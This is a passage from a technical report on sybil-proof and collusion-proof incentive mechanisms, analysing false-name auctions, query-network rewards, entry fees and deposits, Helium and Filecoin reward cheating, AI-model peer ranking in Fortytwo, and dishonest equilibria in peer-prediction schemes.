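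Bob can exploit strong transitive trust by inventing newcomers and reporting that each did ten hours of work for him. The mechanism can't distinguish them from real newcomers with the same record, so Ann works for all of them. Bob only has to do a fixed amount of real work for Ann, however many newcomers he invents. Seuken and Parkes find a mechanism with a weaker form of transitive trust that resists strong attacks like this one, but every mechanism with even weak transitive trust is vulnerable to a milder kind. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) proposes requirements beyond Cheng and Friedman's for resisting the strong attacks.

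Bob's invented work is much like the provider's invented hour of service. The accounting problem is close to elicitation because it involves unverifiable reports about private dealings. But Ann knows first-hand what Bob has done for her, while a network that pays for service between strangers has no first-hand evidence of that service.

### Auctions with false names

Economists usually call a mechanism *false-name-proof* if nobody gains by lying or by taking part under several names. Makoto Yokoo and colleagues introduced the idea for internet auctions. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction charges each winner the value the other bidders lose because she takes part, which makes honest bidding best for anyone with a single identity. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna report that Yokoo and colleagues showed this auction is not false-name-proof.

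Suppose two items are for sale. A rival values the pair at $8 but has no use for one alone, and Carol values each item at $3. The rival should win, but Carol enters under two names and has each bid $8 for a different item. Both names win, and neither pays anything because its presence doesn't reduce what the others get, which is worth $8 with or without it.

Yokoo and colleagues also proved that no false-name-proof auction of several items can always give them to those who value them most. The same rival shows why:

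1. Suppose the other two bidders each want a different item and value it at $7. They should win, and either would still win if she valued her item at just over $1. Honest bidding is best only if a winner's price doesn't depend on her own bid, so each can pay at most $1.
2. A single bidder who values each item at $7 could enter as those two bidders. To give her no reason to do so, the auction must charge her at most $2 for both.
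3. Carol, who should lose, can now claim that each item is worth $7 to her. She wins both for at most $2 and gains at least $4.

The loss of efficiency can be large. According to Mazorra Roig and Della Penna, under mild assumptions, a false-name-proof auction of m goods can guarantee at most 2/(m + 1) of the best possible total value. With nine goods, that is 20%.

Randomness can help in sybil-proof auctions where buyers invite other buyers, which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) study in *Probabilistic Mechanism Design in Diffusion Auctions*. Earlier work had shown that without randomness, such an auction can perform arbitrarily badly if it never loses the seller money. In their basic design, the buyers form a chain, and each buyer after the first wins with a probability equal to the amount by which her bid exceeds the highest earlier bid. If she wins, she pays the average of those two bids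 to the first buyer as a reward for inviting others.

In an example from Zhang, Li and colleagues, four buyers value the item at 0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. The last buyer wins with probability 0.6 and pays 0.7 if she wins, so she pays 0.42 on average. If she first appears under another name and bids 0.7, each of her two identities wins with probability 0.3, one paying 0.55 and the other 0.85. Her total chance of winning is still 0.6, and her average payment is still 0.42. The winner's value averages 0.72, compared with 0.2 under earlier designs. This basic version earns the seller nothing, but an extended version for general networks earns some revenue and can also be made collusion-proof if the seller accepts less of it.

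The auction is sybil-proof because splitting a bid into steps doesn't change the total. The same invariance can make a mechanism useless. Yaish, Chemaya and colleagues (2025), in *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity*, ask how to measure inequality when people can spread their wealth over several accounts. One person with all the wealth could appear as two people with half each, or as two people with 90% and 10%, so a sybil-proof measure must give the same answer in all three cases. They prove that the sybil-proof measures are exactly those that depend only on total wealth, so none of them can measure inequality. A widely quoted Gini coefficient of 0.88 for Bitcoin may therefore describe inequality among accounts better than inequality among owners.

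None of these results is about elicitation in this report's sense, because bidders report what they want and the seller doesn't need to know whether their reports are true. But the same principle applies to observers, since a rule that sybils can't exploit must not count repeated confirmations as extra evidence. Unanimity meets this requirement because additional observers who agree with the claim don't change the outcome.

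### Why resisting sybils can invite collusion

A mechanism is *sybil-proof* if nobody gains from having extra identities. It is *collusion-proof* if separate people don't gain by coordinating. A flat fee for each observer is collusion-proof but not sybil-proof. Two observers can't raise their fees by coordinating their reports, but one observer with two identities collects two fees.

The two goals can conflict, and researchers have studied this conflict most fully in *query networks*. Someone with a question asks her friends, who either answer or pass it on to their own friends, until somebody knows the answer. She offers rewards to the person who answers and to those who passed the question along, because otherwise they might not bother. But someone in the chain can then pose as several people to collect several rewards, or several people can pose as one if a short chain pays more.

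*Sybil-proof Answer Querying Mechanism* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2020) considers rules that reward only the people in the successful chain, according to their position and the chain's length. It proves that if such a rule gives everyone in the chain something, it can't be both sybil-proof and safe against groups of three who pose as one person.

For example, suppose the people in a chain of three receive $1, $2 and $4, in order. In a chain of two, the first person could pose as the first two people in a chain of three, so she must receive at least $3. The second could pose as the last two, so she must receive at least $6. Someone who answers alone could pose as both people in a chain of two, so she must receive at least $9. But then three people who would have received $7 in total can pose as one person and collect $9. The extra $2 is the middle person's reward, which is included in both the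 $3 and the $6.

The general proof has the same steps. Let x(j, n) be the reward for position j in a chain of length n. Applying sybil-proofness twice gives

x(j, n) ≥ x(j, n+2) + 2x(j+1, n+2) + x(j+2, n+2)

while preventing three people from posing as one requires

x(j, n) ≤ x(j, n+2) + x(j+1, n+2) + x(j+2, n+2)

Both can hold only if the middle person receives nothing. Tang and Zhang (2023) give essentially this short version in *Collusion-proof And Sybil-proof Reward Mechanisms For Query Incentive Networks*.

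If zero rewards are acceptable, one kind of rule remains possible, which Zhang, Zhang and Zhao call the *two-headed mechanism*. The first person in the chain receives a fixed amount a, the person who answers receives a fixed amount b, and everyone in between receives nothing. Someone who answers without any intermediaries receives a + b. The total is always a + b, so neither splitting nor merging can change it. They prove that this is the only rule of its type that is sybil-proof, resists groups of any size posing as one person, and never charges anyone.

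The weakness is in the middle of the chain. If a is $3 and b is $5, the second person in a chain of four receives nothing whether or not she passes the question on. Like the flat fee at the start of this report, this gives her no reason to misbehave but also no reason to help, so even a slight effort could deter her from passing it on.

Giving up some protection against collusion allows everyone to earn something. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao's *double geometric mechanism* pays

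x(j, n) = (1 − α)^(j−1) × α^(n−j) × δ

With α = 1/3 and δ = $9, this gives the rewards in the example: $9 to someone who answers alone, $3 and $6 in a chain of two, and $1, $2 and $4 in a chain of three. The scheme is sybil-proof. Two people gain nothing by posing as one, but three people can gain by doing so. The total reward falls as the chain grows, to about 47 cents for a chain of ten.

Tang and Zhang describe a broader family of rules in which each person receives a fixed fraction of the next person's reward. A designer can make such a rule either sybil-proof or collusion-proof by choosing how the final reward depends on the chain's length. For example, she could always give the person who answers $4 and give everyone else half of the next person's reward. A chain of three would again receive $1, $2 and $4. Three people who posed as one would now get only $4, but someone who answered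 alone could pose as three and collect $7 instead of $4.

The earlier *Sybil-proof Mechanisms in Query Incentive Networks* (2013) uses a weaker form of sybil-proofness, which requires only that creating no sybils is a Nash equilibrium. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao point out that its mechanism protects against sybils only on average, so someone who learns more about the network might still profit from creating them.

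Query networks only resemble elicitation, because the person asking can recognise a correct answer. But their conflict also arises when a designer pays every observer the same fee. If identities are free, the fee must at least halve with each added observer, or one observer could profit by posing as two. A lone observer must therefore earn at least four times what each of three observers would earn, so three observers would gain by posing as one. They would also save the cost of two tests, and the designer would lose two independent readings. No positive fee that depends only on the number of observers can prevent both false identities and this kind of collusion.

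### Five reviews by one customer

The closest result to the designer's problem is Jurca and Faltings's rule for a person who controls all the reviews but one. As the previous section explained, the rule scores the number of positive reviews that person submits as a forecast of the one honest review.

Suppose Alice controls five of the six reviews in their plumber example. The table gives the forecast that each combination implies, calculated from their figures.

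| Positive reviews out of Alice's five | Implied chance that the honest review is positive |
|---|---|
| 0 | 15% |
| 1 | 15% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 3 | 84% |
| 4 | 90% |
| 5 | 90% |

Jurca and Faltings assume that Alice has had one real experience for each identity, in which case honesty is best. But people with false identities often have only one experience, or none.

Suppose Alice has hired the plumber once and was happy. She believes the honest reviewer will be happy too with probability 87%. Under the logarithmic rule, the best match is 84%, so she should submit three positive reviews and two negative ones. If her experience was bad, she puts the probability at 39%, and the best match is 29%, so she should submit two positive reviews and three negative ones. Either way, the rule rewards her for inventing customers who disagree with each other. A designer who knew what Alice was doing could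 work out whether she had been happy, but anyone who took the reviews at face value would count one visit as five.

The payments also require that experiences be only good or bad, that the designer know how common good plumbers are, and that the remaining reviewer be honest and see what an ordinary customer would see. In simulations, the cost rose exponentially once one person controlled more than half of the reviews, and was well above the cost of deterring colluders who can't pay each other.

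Jurca and Faltings also add up the value of all the identities' rewards, which they admit is a simplification when the rewards aren't money. They note that ten accounts with bad reputations on the discussion site Slashdot are worth less than one with a good reputation.

In an open network, the hardest requirement to meet is that the designer must know the size of the coalition, because Alice decides how many identities to create.

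## Restricting entry and making false identities costly

A designer can't see how many identities Alice has but can decide what it takes to create one. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna model this with a function C(x), the total cost to one person of presenting x identities. If identities are free, C(x) is zero and the results of the previous section apply. If the first identity is free and a second has infinite cost, everyone takes part once, and the designer can treat each name as one participant. Real measures fall between these two cases.

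Even the ideal case doesn't guarantee independent observers, since a company that can register only once can still recruit its employees.

### Lists of approved observers

The simplest measure is to admit only approved observers. a16z crypto recommends limits on entry because they justify stronger assumptions about trust. In terms of the coalition lemma, a list of approved observers limits which groups could be colluding.

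Suppose a customer approves twelve universities and data centres that form a regular polygon around Frankfurt. If every report must fit, a claim at the centre is safe as long as no more than five collude. If each has a 10% chance of secretly working for the company, independently of the others, the chance that six or more do is about 1 in 1,850.

That figure assumes independence. If one official picks all twelve, a company that bribes the official can get all twelve at once. Approval also goes out of date, since an observer can later sell her business or hand her signing key to someone else.

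### Checking people

An identity check, using a passport or a company registration for example, ties each account to a person or company the network can sue. *Proof of personhood* is meant to show only that each account belongs to a different living person, without necessarily revealing who.

*Fortytwo* (Larin, Naumenko and colleagues, 2025) mentions two methods, biometric checks and pseudonym parties, and notes that both still have privacy and usability problems. At a pseudonym party, people meet in person at a set time and each receives one credential. Parties in different cities are held simultaneously, so nobody can attend two. This meets Douceur's condition that everyone must be tested at the same time.

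These checks come closest to making the first identity cheap and the second expensive, but the second costs only as much as borrowing someone else's. If people lend their credentials for $20, the 900 sybils that gave a source a 73% chance of filling a committee of three would cost $18,000. A company with 900 loyal employees might pay nothing. Company registrations are a weaker check because one person can own many companies. A personhood check also doesn't verify whether the person has a timing machine, or where it is.

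### Fees and deposits

A fee for each identity is easier to administer. In the earlier example, a network splits $10 equally among identities, and three of them belong to other people. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna add a cost c for each identity, so someone with x identities, facing y that belong to others, earns

R × x/(x + y) − cx

where R is the $10. If an identity costs 10 cents, she earns $2.40 with one and $3.80 with two. She does best with 14, which earn her $6.84.

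If all four participants reason this way, they get into an arms race. In the equilibrium that Mazorra Roig and Della Penna calculate, each of n participants creates about R(n − 1)/(cn²) identities, which here is 18 or 19. Together they spend about $7.50 of the $10 on identities and keep about 62 cents each. Halving the price of an identity doubles the number of identities but doesn't change total spending.

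Their condition for sybil-proofness is that nobody can earn more with several identities than with one, after paying for them. In this example, that requires

c ≥ R × y/((y + 1)(y + 2))

With three other participants, the fee must be at least $1.50, which leaves an honest participant $1.00 of her $2.50 share. With 98 others and $1,000 to split, each share is $10.10 and the fee must be at least $9.90. In a large network, a fee that deters false identities takes nearly all of an honest participant's earnings.

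Changing how the total payment shrinks as observers join doesn't help much. Each arrival had to at least halve the payment per observer when identities were free, and with a fee it must at least halve the profit per observer instead. The owner of false identities also has an advantage because she can skip the tests that honest observers pay to run. A fee works far better if it is low for a person's first identity and high for her second, but charging it that way requires a means of distinguishing first identities from second ones.

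Many DePIN networks use deposits instead. In *Decentralized physical infrastructure networks (DePIN) tokenomics*, a review of 46 sources, Alshater (2025) writes that providers usually lock up some of the network's tokens, which the network can confiscate for poor service or dishonest reports.

A refundable deposit costs little for anyone who expects to get it back. At an interest rate of 5%, locking up $1,000 costs $50 a year. Any further deterrence comes from the threat of confiscation, which requires evidence. If sybils fill a committee, no report contradicts the false claim and nobody loses a deposit. If they only form a majority, they may be able to get an honest observer's deposit confiscated. Deposits therefore depend on reliable checks, such as the audits discussed in the next section.

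Networks can also weight participants by the size of their deposits. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna show that paying rewards in proportion to deposits is sybil-proof, because splitting a deposit among several names doesn't change the total reward. They add that this favours the rich and encourages borrowing. It also doesn't produce independent observers, since someone who owns 90% of the deposits gets 90% of the influence however many names she uses.

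*Trust or Bust* (2025), a survey of attacks on decentralized wireless networks, states that proof-of-work makes sybil attacks nearly impossible in practice. The same objection applies to this claim. Extra identities add no voting power if votes depend on the computing power that participants use, but one owner can still have most of that computing power.

### One identity per device

Software can imitate a phone or a sensor cheaply, so some networks tie each identity to a physical device. The manufacturer puts a secret key in a security chip, where it is hard to copy, and the network accepts only devices from approved manufacturers. SkySafe, which pays people to monitor drones from their roofs, sells its sensors for $949, according to *Crypto backers are betting on real-world service like hotspots and drones* (Roberts, 2025).

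Helium, the best-known network of this kind, pays people to host hotspots, small radio stations that pick up data from devices such as tracking collars for dogs. Contrary Research puts the price of a hotspot at about $400 to $600 and notes that home-built ones earn no rewards. In *HIP News March 2021*, jamiedubs (2021), who edits the network's improvement proposals, wrote that makers of a simpler type of hotspot were installing security chips and that three more manufacturers had applied for approval that month.

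For years, Helium paid hotspots mainly through Proof-of-Coverage. Every hotspot sent out radio signals and acted as a "witness" by reporting signals it heard from nearby hotspots, and the network rewarded them for it. A witness counted as valid only if it was at least 300 metres from the sender. But a hotspot's security chip identifies only the device that signed a message, not its location or owner. Someone with several hotspots in one flat could register false locations to meet this distance rule.

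The scheme attracted many hotspots. APNIC's *Measuring a decentralized network* (2022), by one of the University of California, San Diego researchers who measured the network, reports about 20,000 hotspots in March 2021, 250,000 that November and 400,000 by February 2022. At $400 each, 400,000 hotspots cost $160 million. The researchers found that most users owned one or two hotspots, although an owner with several accounts might look like several users.

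They also found that nominal coverage predicted actual service poorly. A device in the same room as a hotspot got only 73% of its messages through over several days. On a walk outdoors, the places where messages got through didn't match a simple model that assumed coverage within 300 metres of each hotspot. These tests weren't about cheating, but they show that a network can verify the wrong thing even when its participants are honest.

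The Helium Foundation blamed the cheating on a small number of malicious actors and called the scheme an unprecedented triumph overall. In a statement transcribed by RAKwireless, a hotspot maker, Helium's chief executive sounded more worried and described "institutional cheating" as an attack on the network.

Some cheats altered the data in witness reports so that hotspots appeared to hear each other over hundreds or thousands of kilometres. In April 2022, @abhay and @mrpatrick1991 (2022) proposed rejecting any report over more than 100 km. Of nearly 700,000 hotspots, only about 7,000 got more than a tenth of their witness activity from beyond that distance. Nearly a third of the hotspots that would lose over half their activity were already on a list of suspected cheats. The rest may have been undetected cheats or honest hotspots in unusually good places, such as on towers. @abhay and @mrpatrick1991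 acknowledged that cheats could still fake distances below 100 km, though they would earn less.

Hotspots on that denylist earned no coverage rewards. Helium's *Denylist Beta* includes false locations, shared antennas and faked data traffic among the reasons for listing a hotspot. A denylist makes a device work like a deposit, since a cheat who gets caught is left with a $400 box that earns much less. But this again depends on how well cheating is detected.

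An identity on Helium's phone service cost much less. Subscribers earned tokens for letting the company track their location, because the data was supposed to show where new hotspots should go. CoinDesk (2023) found in December that a subscriber could earn back the $20 monthly fee in two days. If the token had kept its price, each subscription would have earned about $300 a month, or 15 times its cost. Helium's later proposal *Reallocate Mobile Mapping Rewards* reported that people had substantially polluted the mapping data by using sophisticated techniques to fake their locations.

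### Sending customers to random suppliers

a16z crypto's other suggestion deals with suppliers who pose as their own customers. If the network picks a supplier at random, a fake customer can't be sure of being sent to herself.

Suppose she pays a price p. With probability q, the network matches her with her own supplier. She then gets p back and also collects a subsidy r from the network. Otherwise she has paid a stranger for a service she doesn't want. Faking pays on average if

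q(p + r) > p, which is the same as r > p(1 − q)/q

| Chance of being matched with herself (q) | Subsidy above which faking pays |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 times the price |
| 0.2 | 4 times the price |
| 0.5 | the price |
| 0.9 | 0.11 times the price |
| 1 (she can choose herself) | zero |

Sybils raise q. If h suppliers belong to other people and she registers s of her own, then q = s/(h + s) and (1 − q)/q = h/s. Faking therefore pays once

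s > h × p/r

In the earlier example of the invented hour of service, the customer paid 60 cents and the network added $1. With 100 other suppliers, she needs more than 60 sybils.

Charging for identities helps here, but she pays the charge only once and can spread it over many fake jobs. Suppose each sybil needs a $400 device. With 158 of them, the most economical number, she makes an average of 38 cents per fake hour and recovers the $63,200 after about 166,000 hours. That takes less than four weeks if every device can claim 24 hours a day. The other suppliers also get paid for the fake jobs that reach them, so they have little reason to complain.

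The formula assumes that she must accept the supplier she gets. If she can cancel for free and try again, a q of 0.1 gives her a 90% chance of reaching her own supplier within 22 attempts. The formula also assumes that a stranger's service is worthless to her. If she can resell it for v, the threshold falls to (p − v)(1 − q)/q.

Random assignment suits services whose location doesn't matter, such as computing that can run anywhere. But a phone has to use a nearby hotspot, and a customer who wants a server in Frankfurt can't accept one in Singapore. Assignment is then limited to local suppliers, so fewer sybils are needed to make faking profitable. At the prices above, four are enough if Frankfurt has five other suppliers, and one is enough in a village with no other hotspot. Random assignment also doesn't stop sybil observers from confirming a false claim.

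### Paying for traffic and storage

Helium's reward scheme matched the last row of the table in August 2020. On the 12th, Helium launched a new way to pay for data and began dividing 32.5% of its monthly tokens among only the hotspots that carried data from devices. Owners could send data through their own hotspots, so q was 1 and any subsidy made faking profitable. According to Helium's *Important Community Update* (2020), useless sensor data was soon earning a large portion of the reward. From the 24th, hotspots received tokens worth only as much as the data had cost to send. This reduced r to zero, so owners who sent junk through their own hotspots could at best break even.

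The network went further in this direction in the summer of 2026, when its voters approved HIP 149, a package that ended Proof-of-Coverage rewards, according to HeliumGeek's *What is HIP 149*. Hotspots that used to earn only by sending signals and witnessing each other may now earn nothing. Helium's main objection to the old scheme was that it paid hotspots for existing instead of for being useful, not that hotspots cheated.

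Much of Helium's traffic now comes from mobile carriers, which pay about 10 cents per gigabyte to route their subscribers' data through people's hotspots. Hotspot owners get a target minimum of 5 cents and a maximum of 30 cents per gigabyte, depending on the token's price. A further proposal, *HIP-150*, would multiply pay at valuable sites, so a site with a multiplier of five would earn 50 cents. Solana Compass reported in August 2026 that no vote on it had opened. The formula gives the following thresholds for someone who has to pay the carriers' price herself.

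| Owner's pay per gigabyte | Subsidy above the 10-cent price | Faking pays if q is above |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cents (minimum) | none | never |
| 30 cents (maximum) | 20 cents | 0.33 |
| 50 cents (HIP-150, multiplier of five) | 40 cents | 0.20 |

Helium says that the minimum was propping up owners' earnings when it made its announcement, so faking would have lost money at the carriers' price.

But a hotspot owner with a phone can usually connect to her own hotspot, which makes q close to 1, and she doesn't pay the carriers' price. On a flat-rate plan, an extra gigabyte costs her nothing. If she earned 30 cents per gigabyte, she would recover the price of a $20 plan after 67 gigabytes; at 5 cents, she would need 400. The limit on how much of each subscriber's data can earn rewards is therefore important. Helium's *What is Rewardable Data?* describes such a limit and excludes speed tests and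 "abuse or gaming traffic". The partner carriers must also authorise the traffic, so Helium now relies partly on an approved list of customers.

Filecoin, which launched in 2020 and pays people to store files, faced an even clearer case of self-dealing. Alshater gives Filecoin's two storage proofs as examples of verifying physical work. Proof-of-Replication shows that a provider has made its own copy of a file, and Proof-of-Spacetime shows that it keeps the copy over time. Neither can show that anyone wanted the file, so a provider can fill its disks with random data, act as its own client and pay itself.

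Filecoin responded with the Filecoin Plus programme. Approvers, first called notaries and later allocators, give clients they consider genuine an allowance called DataCap. Data stored under this allowance counts ten times as much towards the provider's share of the rewards. The proofs still check the storage, but people judge whether the client and the data are real.

The multiplier makes that judgement very valuable. If fake clients get approval for data that fills a tenth of the network's storage, and nobody else has approved data, that tenth collects 53% of the rewards. A provider could share some of these rewards with a corrupt approver, or apply to several honest ones under different names. Filecoin Plus therefore moves the sybil problem from the storage proofs to the approvals.

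### AI models that rank each other's answers

Fortytwo is a network in which AI models answer a user's question and then rank one another's answers. The evidence for it comes from its five designers, Larin and colleagues, who described it in October 2025.

Each participant, or node, submits an answer, compares random pairs of answers, excluding its own, and briefly explains each choice. The network combines the comparisons into a ranking and gives more weight to nodes with a good reputation. In the paper's attack model, one person runs several nodes that submit low-effort answers, rank each other highly and rank everyone else poorly.

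A node must pass tests in every subject it claims to know before it can enter. The tests vary at random so that nodes can't memorise them. Larin and colleagues call the computation these tests require a "compute stake" and prefer it to a financial deposit, which favours the wealthy. If a node's reputation falls too low, the reputation is reset to zero and the node must take the tests again.

This keeps out incompetent nodes but, as with the tests that Douceur analysed, one competent model can pass under many names. Entry is also easier for specialists in subjects where the network lacks expertise, so an attacker can target those subjects. Larin and colleagues say that nobody can buy a reputation because it belongs to a cryptographic key, but the key's owner can sell the key.

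The network also penalizes nodes that support each other too often, measured by how often one node ranks another in the top half. In a group of 35, chance alone would produce a rate of about 51%, and the penalty typically starts at 1.2 times that rate, or 62%. With the penalty at the lower end of its usual range, two nodes that always support each other keep about 2% of their weight. Two nodes that support each other 60% of the time lose nothing, because they are below the threshold.

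The rule can also penalize honest judges. If a model's answers belong in the top half 90% of the time, a node that ranks them correctly looks like a colluder, and the formula cuts the weight to about 6%.

In simulations by Larin and colleagues, running more than one node is never profitable if entry costs far more than operation and the penalty is strong enough. However, their formula for the attacker's revenue leaves out the 62% threshold, so even two nodes that support each other only as often as chance predicts would keep about 0.6% of their revenue. The formula therefore comes close to assuming that running extra nodes is unprofitable.

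In the main test, 35 nodes answered 198 graduate-level science questions and got 85.9% right, compared with 68.7% when the same models decided by majority vote. Adding irrelevant text to the questions lowered the score by only 0.12 points. When up to 30% of nodes gave random or hostile rankings, accuracy stayed above 70%.

These results show that the ranking method can pick good answers and tolerate some bad judges, but they don't cover the case where one owner earns a good reputation with many nodes and then uses it to push through a false answer. The 35 nodes ran only three different models, so passing an entry test is weak evidence that nodes are independent.

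### What restriction costs

Every entry requirement also turns away some honest observers. In the earlier hexagon, six observers protected the centre against two colluders. If one of the six refuses to show a passport, the remaining five protect it against only one. Selective entry probably also slows a network's growth. Helium had 400,000 hosts within three years of its first hotspot, and a committee approving hosts one at a time would be unlikely to match that.

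Requiring approval from several gatekeepers makes the entry process harder to corrupt. Suppose there are five gatekeepers, each with an independent 10% chance of being corrupt. If one approval is enough, a fake observer has a 41% chance of finding a corrupt gatekeeper. If she needs three, the chance that enough gatekeepers are corrupt is below 1%. But if each gatekeeper also wrongly rejects a fifth of honest applicants, the three-approval rule turns away about 6% of them. Existing observers may want more applicants turned away, because newcomers share their income.

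A list of cheats also needs a gatekeeper to decide who goes on it. Helium says that its community produces the denylist so that no single body controls the network, and that the Helium Foundation has never run one. Someone still has to write the program that flags suspicious hotspots. Owners who think their hotspot was flagged by mistake can check its registered location and then ask for further analysis in a chat channel. A listed hotspot can still carry data and earn money from it, which limits the harm to an honest owner. HIP-150 would add another gatekeeping decision because, according to Solana Compass, the system would set each hotspot's multiplier by the value of its location.

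Checking who and where people are also reduces their privacy. Lee, in *Helium Mobile's "free" phone service has a steep cost*, objects that the phone company's location tracking can reveal a subscriber's visits to doctors, protests and places of worship. The company collected this information from honest subscribers but not from cheats, who sent false locations. A location network must also know its observers' positions to interpret their readings. If it publishes their names as well, to show that they are independent, a company that wants a false report knows whom to approach.

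## Trusted observers, audits and what they must cover

A designer who can't keep out false identities may still have a few observers she trusts, such as machines she runs herself. These might steer the other observers towards honesty when the payments allow several equilibria, or expose a lie that all the others have agreed to tell. A trusted observer that is good enough for the first task can be useless for the second.

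### A small chance of meeting an honest observer

A lemma by Milionis and colleagues makes steering look easy. If there is any positive chance that one observer is *unconditionally honest*, meaning she tells the truth whatever she is paid, then honesty is the only equilibrium of the cross-checking mechanism.

The proof starts with n observers, one of whom is honest with probability p₀. The mechanism pairs observers at random, so any other observer has a chance of about p₀/n of facing an honest partner. Against that partner, a lie earns strictly less than the truth. Against anyone else, a dishonest equilibrium earns her at most what the honest equilibrium would. Overall, she expects to earn strictly less by lying, so no dishonest equilibrium can exist.

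In March 2025, Milionis and colleagues wrote "less than" for the second case. The 2026 version has "less than or equal to", which allows ties, such as the earlier one between honest reporting and all observers swapping "high" and "low".

The proof still wrongly compares what an observer earns in a dishonest equilibrium with what she would earn if everyone were honest. But the equilibrium breaks down only if some observer gains by changing her own report while the others keep lying.

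Suppose two observers' readings match 80% of the time, "high" and "low" are equally common, and an observer earns $1 if her report matches her partner's. Suppose also that all the strategic observers swap the two words, reporting "high" for "low" and "low" for "high". If an observer's partner is honest with probability h, she earns 0.2 + 0.6h on average by being honest and 0.8 − 0.6h by swapping, so honesty earns her more only if h is above one half.

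At h = 1%, swapping earns her about 79 cents. In the honest equilibrium she would earn 80, so the comparison in the proof favours honesty. But if she alone switched to honesty, she would earn about 21 cents.

| What the strategic observers do | The honest equilibrium pays more if h exceeds | A lone observer gains by turning honest if h exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| swap "high" and "low" | 0% | 50% |
| always say "high" | 40% | 62.5% |

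### The same test in the cross-checking mechanism

The cross-checking payments are more elaborate than a dollar for agreement, but the swap survives there too. Suppose good and poor connections are equally common, the source can't interfere, and two observers test at the same moment with these probabilities:

| Connection | Both read "high" | Both read "low" | Each of the two mixed outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
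| Good | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Poor | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The source is identifiable and the readings are informative about each other, so the conditions of the main theorem hold. If both observers swap their readings, their reports about a good connection look exactly like honest reports about a poor one. The source then scores best by announcing the poor connection's distribution and calling its connection poor. The observers look up that distribution and also call the connection poor, and everyone collects the bonus. The reverse happens with a poor connection, so the designer gets the wrong answer every time.

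If her partner is honest with probability 10%, an observer who reads "high" averages 0.07, leaving the bonus aside, by reporting "low" and forecasting accordingly. If she reports "high", she averages at most −0.31, whatever her forecast. Swapping remains strictly better until the chance of an honest partner reaches about 42%. The source still does best by going along with the swap, because most reports fit it. Honesty is therefore not the only equilibrium, and the lemma doesn't hold as stated.

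Milionis and colleagues argue that a large network makes their assumption more plausible, since at least one of many independent observers is probably honest. If each of 100 observers has an independent 5% chance of being honest, at least one of them is honest with probability 99.4%. But any given partner still has only a 5% chance of being honest, however many observers there are, and that is far too low to stop the swap.

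*Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) shows that relabelling is a general problem. The result covers payment rules that don't depend on how the signals are distributed. If such a rule makes honesty a strict equilibrium for every distribution that meets the paper's conditions, it also makes every consistent relabelling a strict equilibrium for all of those distributions. Each relabelling also pays at least as much in total as honesty under some distribution.

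This is because observers who honestly report on a poor connection produce the same distribution of reports as observers who swap their reports on a good one. The rule's payments therefore have the same distribution too, and an observer who considers deviating faces the same choice in both cases.

Kong and Schoenebeck describe these equilibria as unnatural and risky because they require extreme coordination. They design a rule under which honesty pays strictly more than any other equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy, apart from relabellings. Strangers reviewing a restaurant are unlikely to agree to call good meals bad, but observers who all run the same downloaded program could do the equivalent after one software update.

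### Making the honest observer count

Jurca and Faltings (2005), in *Eliminating Undesired Equilibrium Points from Incentive Compatible Reputation Mechanisms*, had already tested equilibria against deviations by a single rater. They score each rater against a trusted report with probability q, and calculate how large q must be for honesty to earn more than any other strategy that is still an equilibrium. For the peer-prediction method with two kinds of service and signals that are wrong 10% of the time, q usually has to be between 60% and 80%. In their examples with four to six kinds of service, it ranges from 40% to 81%. Eliminating every dishonest equilibrium could require a larger q.

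The designer can meet these percentages even if most observers are not trustworthy. Jurca and Faltings point out that she can score many people against one trusted report, as long as she waits until all of them have reported. If she runs one observer herself and pairs everyone else with it, each of them is certain to have an honest partner.

She could also pay more for matches in those pairings. In the agreement example, suppose a match with the trusted observer pays $100 and any other match pays $1. Honesty then beats swapping once the chance of meeting the trusted observer exceeds about 1%, instead of 50%. This works only if she knows which observer to trust and the others don't find out whom they will face until after they report. According to the lemma, the same result would hold even if nobody knew who was honest.

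A hierarchy can let a trusted observer check only a few people and still give the rest a reason to be honest. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) describes a scheme by de Alfaro and colleagues for students who grade each other's work. The teacher checks the students at the top of a tree, and the scheme scores each lower layer against the layer above. The top students have reason to be honest, so the next layer does too, and so on down the tree. Honesty is the only equilibrium if all the students know which layer they are in.

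Some payment rules also make lazy equilibria easier to break. Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown (2019), in *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems*, discuss a rule by Dasgupta and Ghosh that rewards agreement on the same task and deducts for agreement across different tasks. They report that under this rule, a small fraction of always-truthful people makes honesty the unique equilibrium. When people always give the same answer, the deduction cancels their reward and they earn nothing. Even a small chance of an honest partner then gives honesty a positive expected payment, though it may not be worth the effort. That reasoning doesn't extend to people who swap labels, because their reports agree with each other as reliably as honest ones.

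### What one trusted observer can't see

Steering works on observers who each want to maximise their own pay. A source that owns the other observers cares about its total payoff, so it may give up a few dollars of their fees to get a false claim accepted.

By the coalition lemma, the trusted observers' signals must then identify the source on their own. In the earlier map, where one unit is 100 km, suppose the designer trusts only the observer at (0,0). A source at (1,1) that claims to be at (2,2) delays its replies to her by 1.4 ms and tells its own observers what to report. The trusted observer honestly reports 283 km, which matches the false claim.

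To rule this out, the trusted observers must surround the claimed location.

One trusted observer is sometimes enough. If she is in the Frankfurt data centre where the server is supposed to be, a reply within 0.1 ms shows that the server is within 10 km of her, because a more distant server couldn't answer that fast. Similarly, one trusted tester with a fast enough connection can catch a source that exaggerates its bandwidth, unless the source borrows capacity.

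Once trusted observers identify the source, the designer can score the source's claim against the trusted readings and ignore the other observers. The reason to keep untrusted observers is that trusted readings may be too expensive to collect for every claim.

### Checking only some claims

An audit is a check that reveals the truth, such as an unannounced visit to the data centre. Suppose a lie is worth g to the source, the designer audits each claim with probability a, and a liar she catches keeps the gain but pays a penalty F. Lying loses money on average if

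aF > g

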